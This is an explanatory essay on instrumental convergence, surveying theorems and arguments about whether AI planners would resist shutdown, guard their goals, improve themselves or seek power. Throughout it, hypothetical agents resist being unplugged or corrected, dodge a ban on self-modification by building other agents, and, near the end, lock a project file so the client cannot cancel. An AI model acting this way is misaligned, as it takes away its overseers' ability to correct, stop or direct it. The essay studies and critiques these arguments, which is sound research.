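If the chess robot spends a day rewriting its search program, it gives up eight wins. Raising its success rate from 80% to 85% would bring half a win more each day, or 182 over the next 364 days. The rewrite is worthwhile if it raises the success rate by more than about 0.22 percentage points. With ten days left, the same five-point improvement would bring five wins, so the robot would do better to keep playing. As with guarding the plug, the value of the rewrite depends heavily on the length of the horizon.

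Omohundro considers it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. If designers made a system averse to changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and change that instead. This is a good objection to a narrow rule against editing code. The objection fails if the system's goal gives a low score to any more capable successor, however it comes about, because the system would then have no reason to look for a way around the rule.

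A few goals give a planner reasons not to improve itself. The LessWrong Wiki gives the examples of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) adds the case of an agent that others would treat worse if they knew it was rational.

Salib objects more broadly that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor could threaten them just as it could threaten people. He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips but came to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor using the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but the first AI wanted bent metal and now has a powerful rival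 for the supply of metal.

Real systems pick up goals that differ from what their training rewarded. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so every key was useful. When the researchers gave the AI an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib adds that an AI couldn't simply copy such a learned goal into its successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody knows how to read.

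On this basis, he argues that AI systems will probably learn to recognize the danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to pass on their goals reliably. He predicts that progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way." Because people currently decide which systems to train, continued progress would not refute his prediction.

The argument is strongest for improvement by retraining. A chess robot that makes its existing search run twice as fast has the same goal afterwards. Salib accepts that better hardware is less risky, but replies that it might require building a semiconductor factory, which people would notice, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities. But more efficient code doesn't require a factory. Omohundro also expected planners to study themselves carefully before making changes, because an error in the goal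 could affect everything they did afterwards. So he and Salib disagree more about how many improvements a planner could safely make than about what it would want.

### Keeping the same goal

Salib and Omohundro both assume that a planner wants to keep the goal it has. The standard argument for this resembles the one for survival. Omohundro says the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of an AI that wants to maximize paper clips and considers preserving ecosystems instead. The AI compares the two goals by how many paper clips would result, so it nearly always keeps the one it has.

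This depends on how the planner evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its scoring rule with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. They ask whether three kinds of agent would use it:

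- A hedonistic agent scores future events by whatever rule it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present rule, but doesn't realize that changing the rule will change how it plays.
- A realistic agent uses its present rule and predicts how it will play after the change.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the agent gets an average reward of 0.6 per move while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying, and that it values a reward 10% less for each move it has to wait. A steady reward of 1 per move is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent can make a normal move while it changes the rule, so its play gets worse only from the next move.

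| Agent | Value of keeping the rule | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. A realistic agent that starts with the best plan will make only changes that leave its behaviour just as good by its original scoring rule. It will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in that rule. The hedonistic agent abandons chess, and Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it might then care only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, but it might equally not care whether anyone shut it down. So a planner could develop a strong interest in survival because it failed to preserve its goal, although they don't establish when this would happen.

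The proof for realistic agents assumes that the outside world doesn't react to changes in the agent's scoring rule, but in practice other agents may. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and reveals it to deter attackers. He also mentions a defeated military system that accepts new goals to keep some of its old ones. In each case, the planner gives up part of its goal because that serves the goal better than refusing.

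### The timing problem

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires a planner to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The theory of instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

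In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting any of her goals. On this argument, Marian was never irrational.

One critic who used this example in an online discussion of the paper replied that her mistake happens on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall blue, and she knows that keeping the goal is necessary for getting it painted. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic responded that the irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means, which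 happens before the failure.

Other readers said that the argument fits only agents that ignore the future or judge it by the goals they will have later. An agent that wants as many paper clips as possible over its lifetime already cares about tomorrow's paper clips, and dropping the goal would mean fewer of them. Southan replied that the argument does not depend on short-sightedness, and that the disagreement might be about what it means to have a goal. He also accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper claims only that abandoning the goal would not be irrational, and it does not predict that AI systems will do so.

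The critics have the stronger argument about planners like Omohundro's robot. Such a planner chooses today's action by its effect on total chess wins, so it counts the wins it would lose by switching to checkers, whatever it might care about later. If the timing argument defeated the case for goal preservation, it would also defeat the case for survival, because an unplugged robot has no goals and so cannot neglect any.

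But Southan, Ward and Semler show that goal preservation doesn't follow from having a goal and being rational in their sense. The planner must also judge the future by its present goal, which separates the realistic agent from the hedonistic one. People don't always do this. Someone training for a marathon may expect to lose interest in running after having children, yet do nothing to keep that interest.

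### Which goals lead to which wishes

The table below assumes a planner that judges the future by its present goal, understands its own situation and has no conflicting goals.

| Goal | Stay running? | Make copies? | Improve itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the current game | Until the game ends | Hardly ever | Only if it pays off before the end |
| Keep one archive readable for a century | Itself or a replacement | A few spares | Enough to do the job |
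| Maximize the games this machine wins | Yes | No, since they compete with it | Yes |
| Maximize the games won by any machine | While it adds wins | Yes, until players or parts run out | Yes |

The widest range of these goals would lead the planner to improve itself, provided that it has time to benefit and can make the change without altering its goal. It would expand by copying itself only if its goal were open-ended and did not depend on which machine did the work. With any of the four goals, the planner would resist changes to its goal while there was something left to achieve, unless accepting a change served the current goal better.

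The last two goals would be hard to tell apart by watching the robot, because it would make the same moves with either when playing alone. The difference might show only when it had the chance to build a second robot.

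## How many possible goals favour staying on

The instrumental convergence thesis is about a wide range of final goals, so a few examples such as the chess robot cannot establish it. Whoever chooses the examples can choose goals that fit the conclusion. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove the thesis by describing a situation mathematically, considering every goal an agent might have in it, and working out the proportion for which staying on is the best choice.

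The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used in the 2019 debate. In these models, an agent's actions move it between states, and the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects for each step it spends there. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen, and the usual reward is the points scored.

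The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how patient the agent is. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. If γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as rewards now. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy yields the most discounted reward possible. V*(s) is that maximum when the agent starts in state s.

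Imagine a games robot that someone is about to switch off. It can allow this, or it can roll into a lobby with three doors, which lead to a chess room, a checkers room and a Go room. If it enters the lobby, it has to pick a door at the next step. Once it enters a room it plays that game forever, and once it is off it stays off.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well the agent could do from a state, on average, across the reward functions it might have:

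POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E means the average over reward functions, and R(s) is the reward for being in the current state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects it whatever it does next. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step. Without this scaling, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. When the robot is off, it collects the same reward R forever, so V* is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R, which averages 0.5, so the robot's power when off is 0.5. From the lobby, the robot can go to whichever room has the highest reward. The highest of three random numbers averages 0.75, so its power there is 0.75. With nine rooms it would be 0.9.

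Power in this sense can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Turner gives an example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theory on the forum LessWrong. Two roommates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The roommate who chooses the shop has more power over the afternoon but less over the following year.

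### Counting the goals

A very patient robot will spend nearly all of its time in one of the four end states, so it should head for the one with the highest reward. If all four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. Being off is therefore best with probability 1/4. With *k* rooms instead of three, the probability is 1/(*k* + 1), or 10% for nine rooms.

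An impatient robot is less likely to avoid the switch. If γ is 0, it compares only the rewards for being off and for standing in the lobby, and each is better half the time. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and there are three rooms, the chance that being off is best is 1/2 − γ/4, or 37.5% when γ is 0.5. This fits the earlier finding that a planner has more reason to protect itself when it cares about a longer future.

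Turner and colleagues also count reward functions without using random numbers. Suppose the rewards are 5 for being off, 3 for chess, 2 for checkers and 1 for Go, so this patient robot does best by being off. The same four numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six put the 5 on being off, and the other 18 put it on a game. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean a majority of such rearrangements.

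Their proofs take any set of rewards that makes being off the best choice and swap the reward for being off with the reward for chess. In the example, chess is then worth 5 and being off is worth 3, so the robot should stay on. Every relabelling that favours being off therefore has a partner that favours staying on. Some relabellings that favour staying on, such as those that put the 5 on Go, are left unpaired.

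Turner and colleagues prove two general results in this way. The first compares two states, A and B. If the options from A include a copy of the options from B, apart from the names of the states involved, then A has at least as much power as B under most relabellings. The second compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If one part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, and the agent has no other way into either part, then entering the larger part is optimal under at least as many relabellings as entering the smaller one.

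These results hold for any degree of patience, but they require a close match between the two sets of options. Turner and colleagues also prove a version with looser conditions for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. This version covers both the games robot and Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state and stays there, while a living player can reach thousands of other situations and remain in them. For most ways of assigning rewards to these situations, the best policy avoids immediate death, though few of these reward assignments resemble the game's real scoring.

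Turner and colleagues' definition of power does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. They describe a small world in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn rewards, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour. Turner also points out that agents seldom hold on to power forever, just as people usually earn money in order to spend it.

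The model represents shutdown as one of many states in which an agent could stay forever. By the same theorem, a patient robot crossing a room will usually not stop forever at any particular spot on the floor, because some other spot probably has a higher reward. But the robot can pass through a spot on its way elsewhere, whereas it can't leave the off state. So the theorem is about avoiding dead ends, and it applies to shutdown only because the model represents being off as a single dead end.

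### Putting more states behind the switch

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this feature to show that the same argument can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the switch sends the agent to a network of states called Dreamland instead of turning it off. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorem about options then implies that most reward functions favour going in.

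Thorstad gives no numbers, but we can calculate some for the games robot. If there are *m* dreams behind the switch and *k* rooms outside, and all their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best end state is behind the switch with probability *m*/(*m* + *k*). With nine dreams and three rooms, this probability is 9/12, or 75%.

| Behind the switch | Outside | Chance that using the switch is best |
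|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 rooms | 25% |
| Off | 9 rooms | 10% |
| 9 dreams | 3 rooms | 75% |
| 9 dreams, all worth the same | 3 rooms | 25% |
| 9 dreams, all worth the same | 3 rooms, all worth the same | 50% |

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could make AI systems safe by offering them a Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second reply, but it abandons the method behind the original result, which counted states as though the agent might value each one differently.

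Defenders could reasonably answer that a single dead end is a fair picture of an ordinary shutdown, because an agent that has been switched off has no choices, while an agent in Dreamland still does. The theorem correctly implies that having choices is better than having none for most of the reward functions it counts. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent values each state independently, as the last two rows of the table show. With the building and the robot's abilities unchanged, the chance that using the switch is best falls from 75% to 25% if the agent values all the dreams alike, then rises to 50% if it also values all the games alike.

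We can therefore learn little about a real agent by counting states unless we know something about how it values them. Suppose the robot cares only about chess, so it gives the chess room a positive value and gives zero to being off, all nine dreams, checkers and Go. It will stay on however many dreams someone adds, because it has to be running to get the only thing it values. This is Omohundro's argument again, and it depends on what the goal is rather than on the number of other possible goals.

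### Drawing desires at random

Gallow tests the thesis with a different model. The agent's desires assign a value to each possible world, meaning a complete history of everything that happens, so the agent can prefer a history in which it dies early. Gallow assumes that these values are random and independent, so learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another. Gallow also assumes that every world's value has the same average and is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it.

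Under these assumptions, an agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either one, however the acts differ. An agent choosing only between surviving and dying is therefore as likely to choose death as survival. Gallow finds three biases when there are more than two acts or when choices come one after another.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that might bring about any of several worlds has an expected value that averages over them, so it is less likely to be very high or very low than that of an act certain to bring about one particular world. The more certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one illustration with three acts, the agent chooses the most predictable act about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. Gallow doubts that this bias favours survival, since a new and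 disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by living than by dying.

Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires now, it will certainly choose *a*, but if it keeps them, it can choose whichever prize it now prefers. Even if it also cares whether its desires change, keeping them gives it the better of two random values, while changing them gives it only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times out of three.

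The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes of random value, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent will probably wait. The arithmetic is the same as for the games robot with nine rooms.

Gallow describes a case where this last bias, towards options that might lead to more choices, works against survival. An agent can choose a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing might lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is likely to play the first round, even though it may die before making them. An agent that went on to play ten rounds would have only a 16%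 chance of surviving them all.

The roulette game is contrived, and in ordinary life dying is a poor way of getting more choices. But Gallow claims only that random desires and rationality don't favour survival on their own, and that the result depends on the decision the agent faces. The biases can also be very small. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

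A reader of an early draft objected that none of Gallow's decisions included the kind of action in dispute, such as developing technology or gathering resources, which puts an agent in a better position to do other things later. Gallow's result about pairs of acts does extend to pairs of complete plans, but the reader pointed out that comparing plans in pairs is the wrong comparison. Suppose there are 100 possible plans, and 90 of them begin with building a tool that makes the rest of the plan possible. Given any two plans, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either, but its favourite of the 100 has a 90% chance of beginning with the tool.

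Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other in such cases. More plans begin with the tool, which makes building it more likely, but those plans may also be less predictable, which makes building it less likely. Gallow did not know which effect would be larger in the reader's example. The reader seems right that one can infer little about the first step from equal odds between complete plans, and Gallow's own example of waiting for prizes illustrates the same point. An argument that agents will favour survival has to show that staying alive opens up many outcomes the agent might value most. That is plausible for most agents, but it is an assumption about the world they live in and can't be derived from the random desires.

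Gallow's model also shares a weakness with the original count, since it assumes that the value an agent places on one world is independent of the value it places on others. Most goals that people can describe don't fit this assumption. An agent that wants paper clips, for example, will value a world with a thousand and one of them slightly more than a world with a thousand.

### A partial defence

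In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is right about the thesis while assuming less about goals. Tarsney considers a finite series of choices and chance events in which every path ends in a final outcome. The agent assigns values to the outcomes and maximizes expected utility. Its values are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values are independent.

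Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could improve its chances whatever it wanted, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger set.

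Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so only one lottery remains. If the agent could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival keeps that lottery available and usually adds others. Such an agent therefore never has a reason to avoid survival, and most goals give it a reason to want it.

Tarsney admits that this takes some idealization. Surviving and doing nothing is rarely the same as being switched off, because an idle computer still uses electricity and its owner may still want the space. If the agent can survive only by disobeying someone, surviving also rules out the outcome in which it obeyed, so an agent that values obedience may prefer to be switched off.

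The theorem also implies that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to gain a wider range of options, but not how large they would be. Suppose the best an agent can expect is worth 0.5 to it when off and 0.9 when running, but it can stay on only by accepting a probability *p* of a disaster worth 0. It should take the risk if 0.9 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.5, or *p* is below about 44%. If staying on were worth only 0.51, *p* would have to be below about 2%, so an agent can strictly prefer to survive and still accept almost no risk to do so.

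Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank all such options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. The proof compares two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while one that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

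| Agent | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the power to prevent it, while an agent that likes only one outcome does better with the power to promote it. To predict which kind of power a random agent will probably choose, we need to know which kind of values is more common. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may therefore have limited use for predicting behaviour.

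The theory makes better predictions when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't be in a better situation, because it can choose its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still decline to pursue such power if doing so required very large sacrifices or if its prospects were already good. The theory predicts much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and have to give up things such as a quiet private life.

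### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power would help with nearly every goal, it doesn't follow that nearly every agent would seize it. Gallow distinguishes the claim that power is useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue. Thorstad distinguishes both from a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

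The chess robot illustrates all three claims. A lock over its power socket is useful whenever someone might unplug it, but fitting one is rational only if the danger is great enough to justify losing a day of chess. Taking over the local power station might protect the robot better than a lock, but this would be rational only if the extra protection was worth the effort and the robot gave little or no weight to the people who needed the electricity.

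Even the claim about usefulness has exceptions. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes longer to choose from, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin considers the two main philosophical accounts, one based on raising the probability of success and the other on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither shows that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal.

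Sharadin also points out that philosophers have often used the same form of argument to reach cheerful conclusions. On one reading of Immanuel Kant, people have a reason to help one another because anyone with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever they want to achieve. So a means can be useful for many goals without being dangerous. An AI system that depended on people for electricity and repairs could have a reason to cooperate with them for as long as it needed them.

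Turner and colleagues' theorems support the claim about usefulness. They also support part of the claim about pursuit, but only for optimal agents in suitable environments. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wanted to help humanity or save the whales would seek it too. Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. But Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Shutdown would be a clear case, since a person who wants to turn off a machine and a machine that acts to stay on cannot both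 succeed.

### Goals that nobody drew at random

Even if most possible goals favour staying on, nearly all the systems people build could have goals that do not. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabellings are more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good rewards. Thorstad develops this point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

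The comparison is fair but limited, because Thorstad's upbringing and human nature made his values likely, while an AI system has only its design and training. Counting possible goals doesn't show how reliably design and training produce the intended values. The theorem would be true whether training made a system indifferent to shutdown 99% of the time or only 1% of the time. Evidence about how training gives a system its goals is much more relevant to real systems than the number of possible goals is.

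Optimal policies are also a poor guide to what a limited agent will do. Turner and colleagues describe a state where half of an enormous number of actions lead to one outcome and half lead to another. From a second state, the agent can reach three outcomes, but two of them each require finding a single correct action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The second state offers more power by the formula, which assumes that the agent always finds the right action. An agent that learns by trial and error would never find those two actions, so it has more usable options in the first state. Similarly, a person could choose the winning lottery numbers, but nobody would say they have the power to win the lottery.

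Their proofs also assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, which is rarely true of real tasks. They expected the main conclusions to carry over, but said the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner had become more critical by May 2023, when he added a note to his LessWrong post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. He mainly objected that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but a trained system need not pursue the rewards that shaped it, as the key-collecting agent showed.

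A follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, avoids some of these problems. It notes that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even roughly optimal. It covers many ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices based on learning. The result depends on whether changing a decision-maker's settings could redirect it towards different outcomes. If most of the outcomes it could aim for require it to stay on, most settings will make it stay on. This removes the need to assume perfect planning, but the result is still a count of possible settings, and training does not pick settings at random.

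Turner's original post offers an analogy for why random goals might matter anyway. If you had good reason to believe that typing random strings would usually make your computer explode, you would not feel safe typing your thesis just because it isn't random, at least until you understood the cause. Tarsney argues similarly, but more cautiously, that if most goals favour seeking power, and it is hard to check a system's goals before using it, developers should not be extremely confident that they have avoided the problem.

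The analogy is persuasive if nobody knows which goals are dangerous. But the chess robot examples already explain a good deal about what makes a planner resist shutdown. Developers can try to avoid those conditions, much as a typist who knew which strings were dangerous could avoid typing them. Developers still need a way to check whether a trained system meets those conditions, and the theorems don't provide one.

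## Whether skill at long tasks brings wanting with it

Unlike the arguments so far, which start with a planner that already has a goal, another argument starts with ability. Its defenders hold that any system able to complete long tasks in the open world must already behave as if it wanted something, and that chess programs are misleading counterexamples because planning is so easy on a chessboard.

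A chess program has complete information about the board and can calculate exactly what each move will do. The rules don't change during a game, and the program doesn't have to buy anything or persuade anyone. Outside games, a planner's model of the world is incomplete and partly wrong. Its plans repeatedly fail, so its success depends heavily on how it responds to each failure.

### A target that survives surprises

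The best-known version of the argument is Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering people who thought that language models had turned out to have few wants, and that anyone who had predicted goal-driven AI should admit the mistake. He replied that the systems of 2023 were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that having few wants and being poor at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact."

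Soares says a system "wants" an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

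Suppose a company tells an AI system to build a factory for electric motors within three years. The system chooses a site, orders machinery and hires contractors. In the fourth month, surveyors find groundwater under the site, so the system has to redesign the foundations. In the ninth month, the transformer supplier announces a year's delay, and the system pays another customer for an earlier place in the queue. Later a neighbour appeals against the building permit, and the system offers to move the loading bay. The system has had to re-plan, acquire a scarce resource and remove an obstacle, and each time it has gone back to work on the factory.

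The original plan could not have covered all of this. In an earlier comment, Soares pointed out that a complete plan for a large and chaotic world would be an enormous decision tree. If thirty events on the project could each turn out in three ways, the tree would need 3³⁰ branches, or about 200 trillion. So the project needs something that can work out the next step when a surprise comes.

The system also has to keep returning to the same target. Suppose that after each setback it has a 90% chance of going back to the factory and otherwise drifts to something else. It will finish a job with three setbacks about 73% of the time, but a job with thirty only about 4%. If the chance of returning rises to 99%, it will finish the longer job about 74% of the time. Persistence therefore matters far more in long tasks than in short ones, and this is the strongest part of Soares's case.

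*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and tests models on simple exercises that target such abilities. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated strongly (0.95) with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This result fits the idea that skill at long tasks brings wanting with it, but a model could do well on both tests while pursuing only the tasks people set.

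### Deep Blue and the flipped board

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute, developed the idea in online supplements to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Road to Wanting* describes wantlike behaviour as a matter of degree. A thermostat holds a house between 70°F and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she inspected the inside. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches forty times, and each time the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. In another colony, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. A driver who has learned a street map can likewise get round a closed road that would stop a driver who had memorized a list of turns.

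Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits on the same scale. It steered the game towards checkmate whatever Kasparov played. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that it did so without any passion for chess, and they expect machines to pursue harder objectives just as persistently without human feelings. They are less certain how hard a task must be to require such persistence. They say a cure for Alzheimer's disease might need only some simple drug discoveries, while a cure for ageing would probably need a strategic, persistent system.

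One reader of Soares's post used his chess example to argue against him. If someone flips the board over or swaps the pieces, a chess program does nothing. If the program still counts as wanting to win, we learn little about how a system will behave in the world from knowing that it wants something. Otherwise, a system can make excellent long plans without wanting anything.

Soares can answer that chess programs want to win only to a degree. That seems right, but it means that a system's wanting extends only to the obstacles it can overcome. Deep Blue could handle any legal move, but no other kind of obstacle. A system that builds factories has to deal with floods, late deliveries and angry neighbours, but it could do so without treating its own shutdown as an obstacle.

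### From finishing the factory to staying on

Soares expects skill at long tasks to bring wanting with it. He argues that once a system excels at getting around whatever blocks its plans, a person who tries to turn it off is "just another wrench" thrown into them. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, but Soares adds that skill at long tasks tends to produce the kind of agent that argument describes.

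Practice at long tasks could teach a system to accept instructions as well as to overcome obstacles. A human project manager building a factory may be brilliant at finding scarce transformers and still, without lacking persistence, stop work on the day the client cancels the project. Clients also cut budgets, add production lines and move deadlines during long projects, and a builder that treated each change as an obstacle would be very bad at the job. However, a system might learn the difference between instructions and obstacles imperfectly, and work around a valid order that resembled an error.

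The other gap is that the factory needs a builder, but not any particular one. Suppose the company replaces the system halfway through, and the new one takes two weeks to read the files. A system that cared only about the factory would have a reason to avoid that delay and to keep good records. If the company had no replacement, the system would have a much stronger incentive to stay on, because the factory wouldn't be finished without it. In both cases the incentive would end when the factory was complete, and so would any use for extra copies of the system.

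A reviewer of Soares's post on LessWrong accepted that any system that pursues long tasks unaided will behave in a goal-directed way, since both phrases describe the same thing. But the reviewer listed three ways to avoid disaster. The system might also want to act with integrity, and that want could override its other goal whenever the two conflicted. Its goal might be of a kind that never made treachery attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. Or people could keep humans involved instead of building such systems. The reviewer complained that Soares had not engaged with any of these.

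Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may pursue a different target from the one people set. Early humans wanted good meals and admiring friends, and pursuing these led them to have many descendants until people invented birth control. If the factory builder really pursued something that merely went along with building factories, it would still have that goal after the factory was cancelled. But whether it did would depend on what its training produced, which we can't infer from the length of the task.

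### Planning without wanting the result

Building the factory involves writing a plan, carrying it out, revising it and choosing what to plan for. A single system could do all four, but it need not. One critic in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X, and may plan just as well for Y if asked. Another reader suggested asking the question again after every surprise. The planner would then revise the factory plan thirty times, each time starting from the question and the current facts.

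A defender of Soares replied that one should look at the whole system, because a program that keeps asking the model for the next step and carries out its answers will return to the factory after every setback, even if the model itself has no goal. Both sides are right about the part they describe. The practical questions are where the goal is stored and who can change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a system could pursue either a goal or its opposite, so it needs a persistent state to track which one it is pursuing. In the defender's example, that state could be one line in a project file, which the client can rewrite in seconds.

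The design can still be unsafe even though the planner has no wishes of its own. Suppose the program queries the planner for the action most likely to result in a finished factory, and the planner has information that the client is having doubts. The best answer may be to lock the project file so that the client cannot cancel. The planner would recommend this only because the chance of finishing was the query's sole criterion. If the query also required leaving the client free to cancel, locking the file would not be acceptable.

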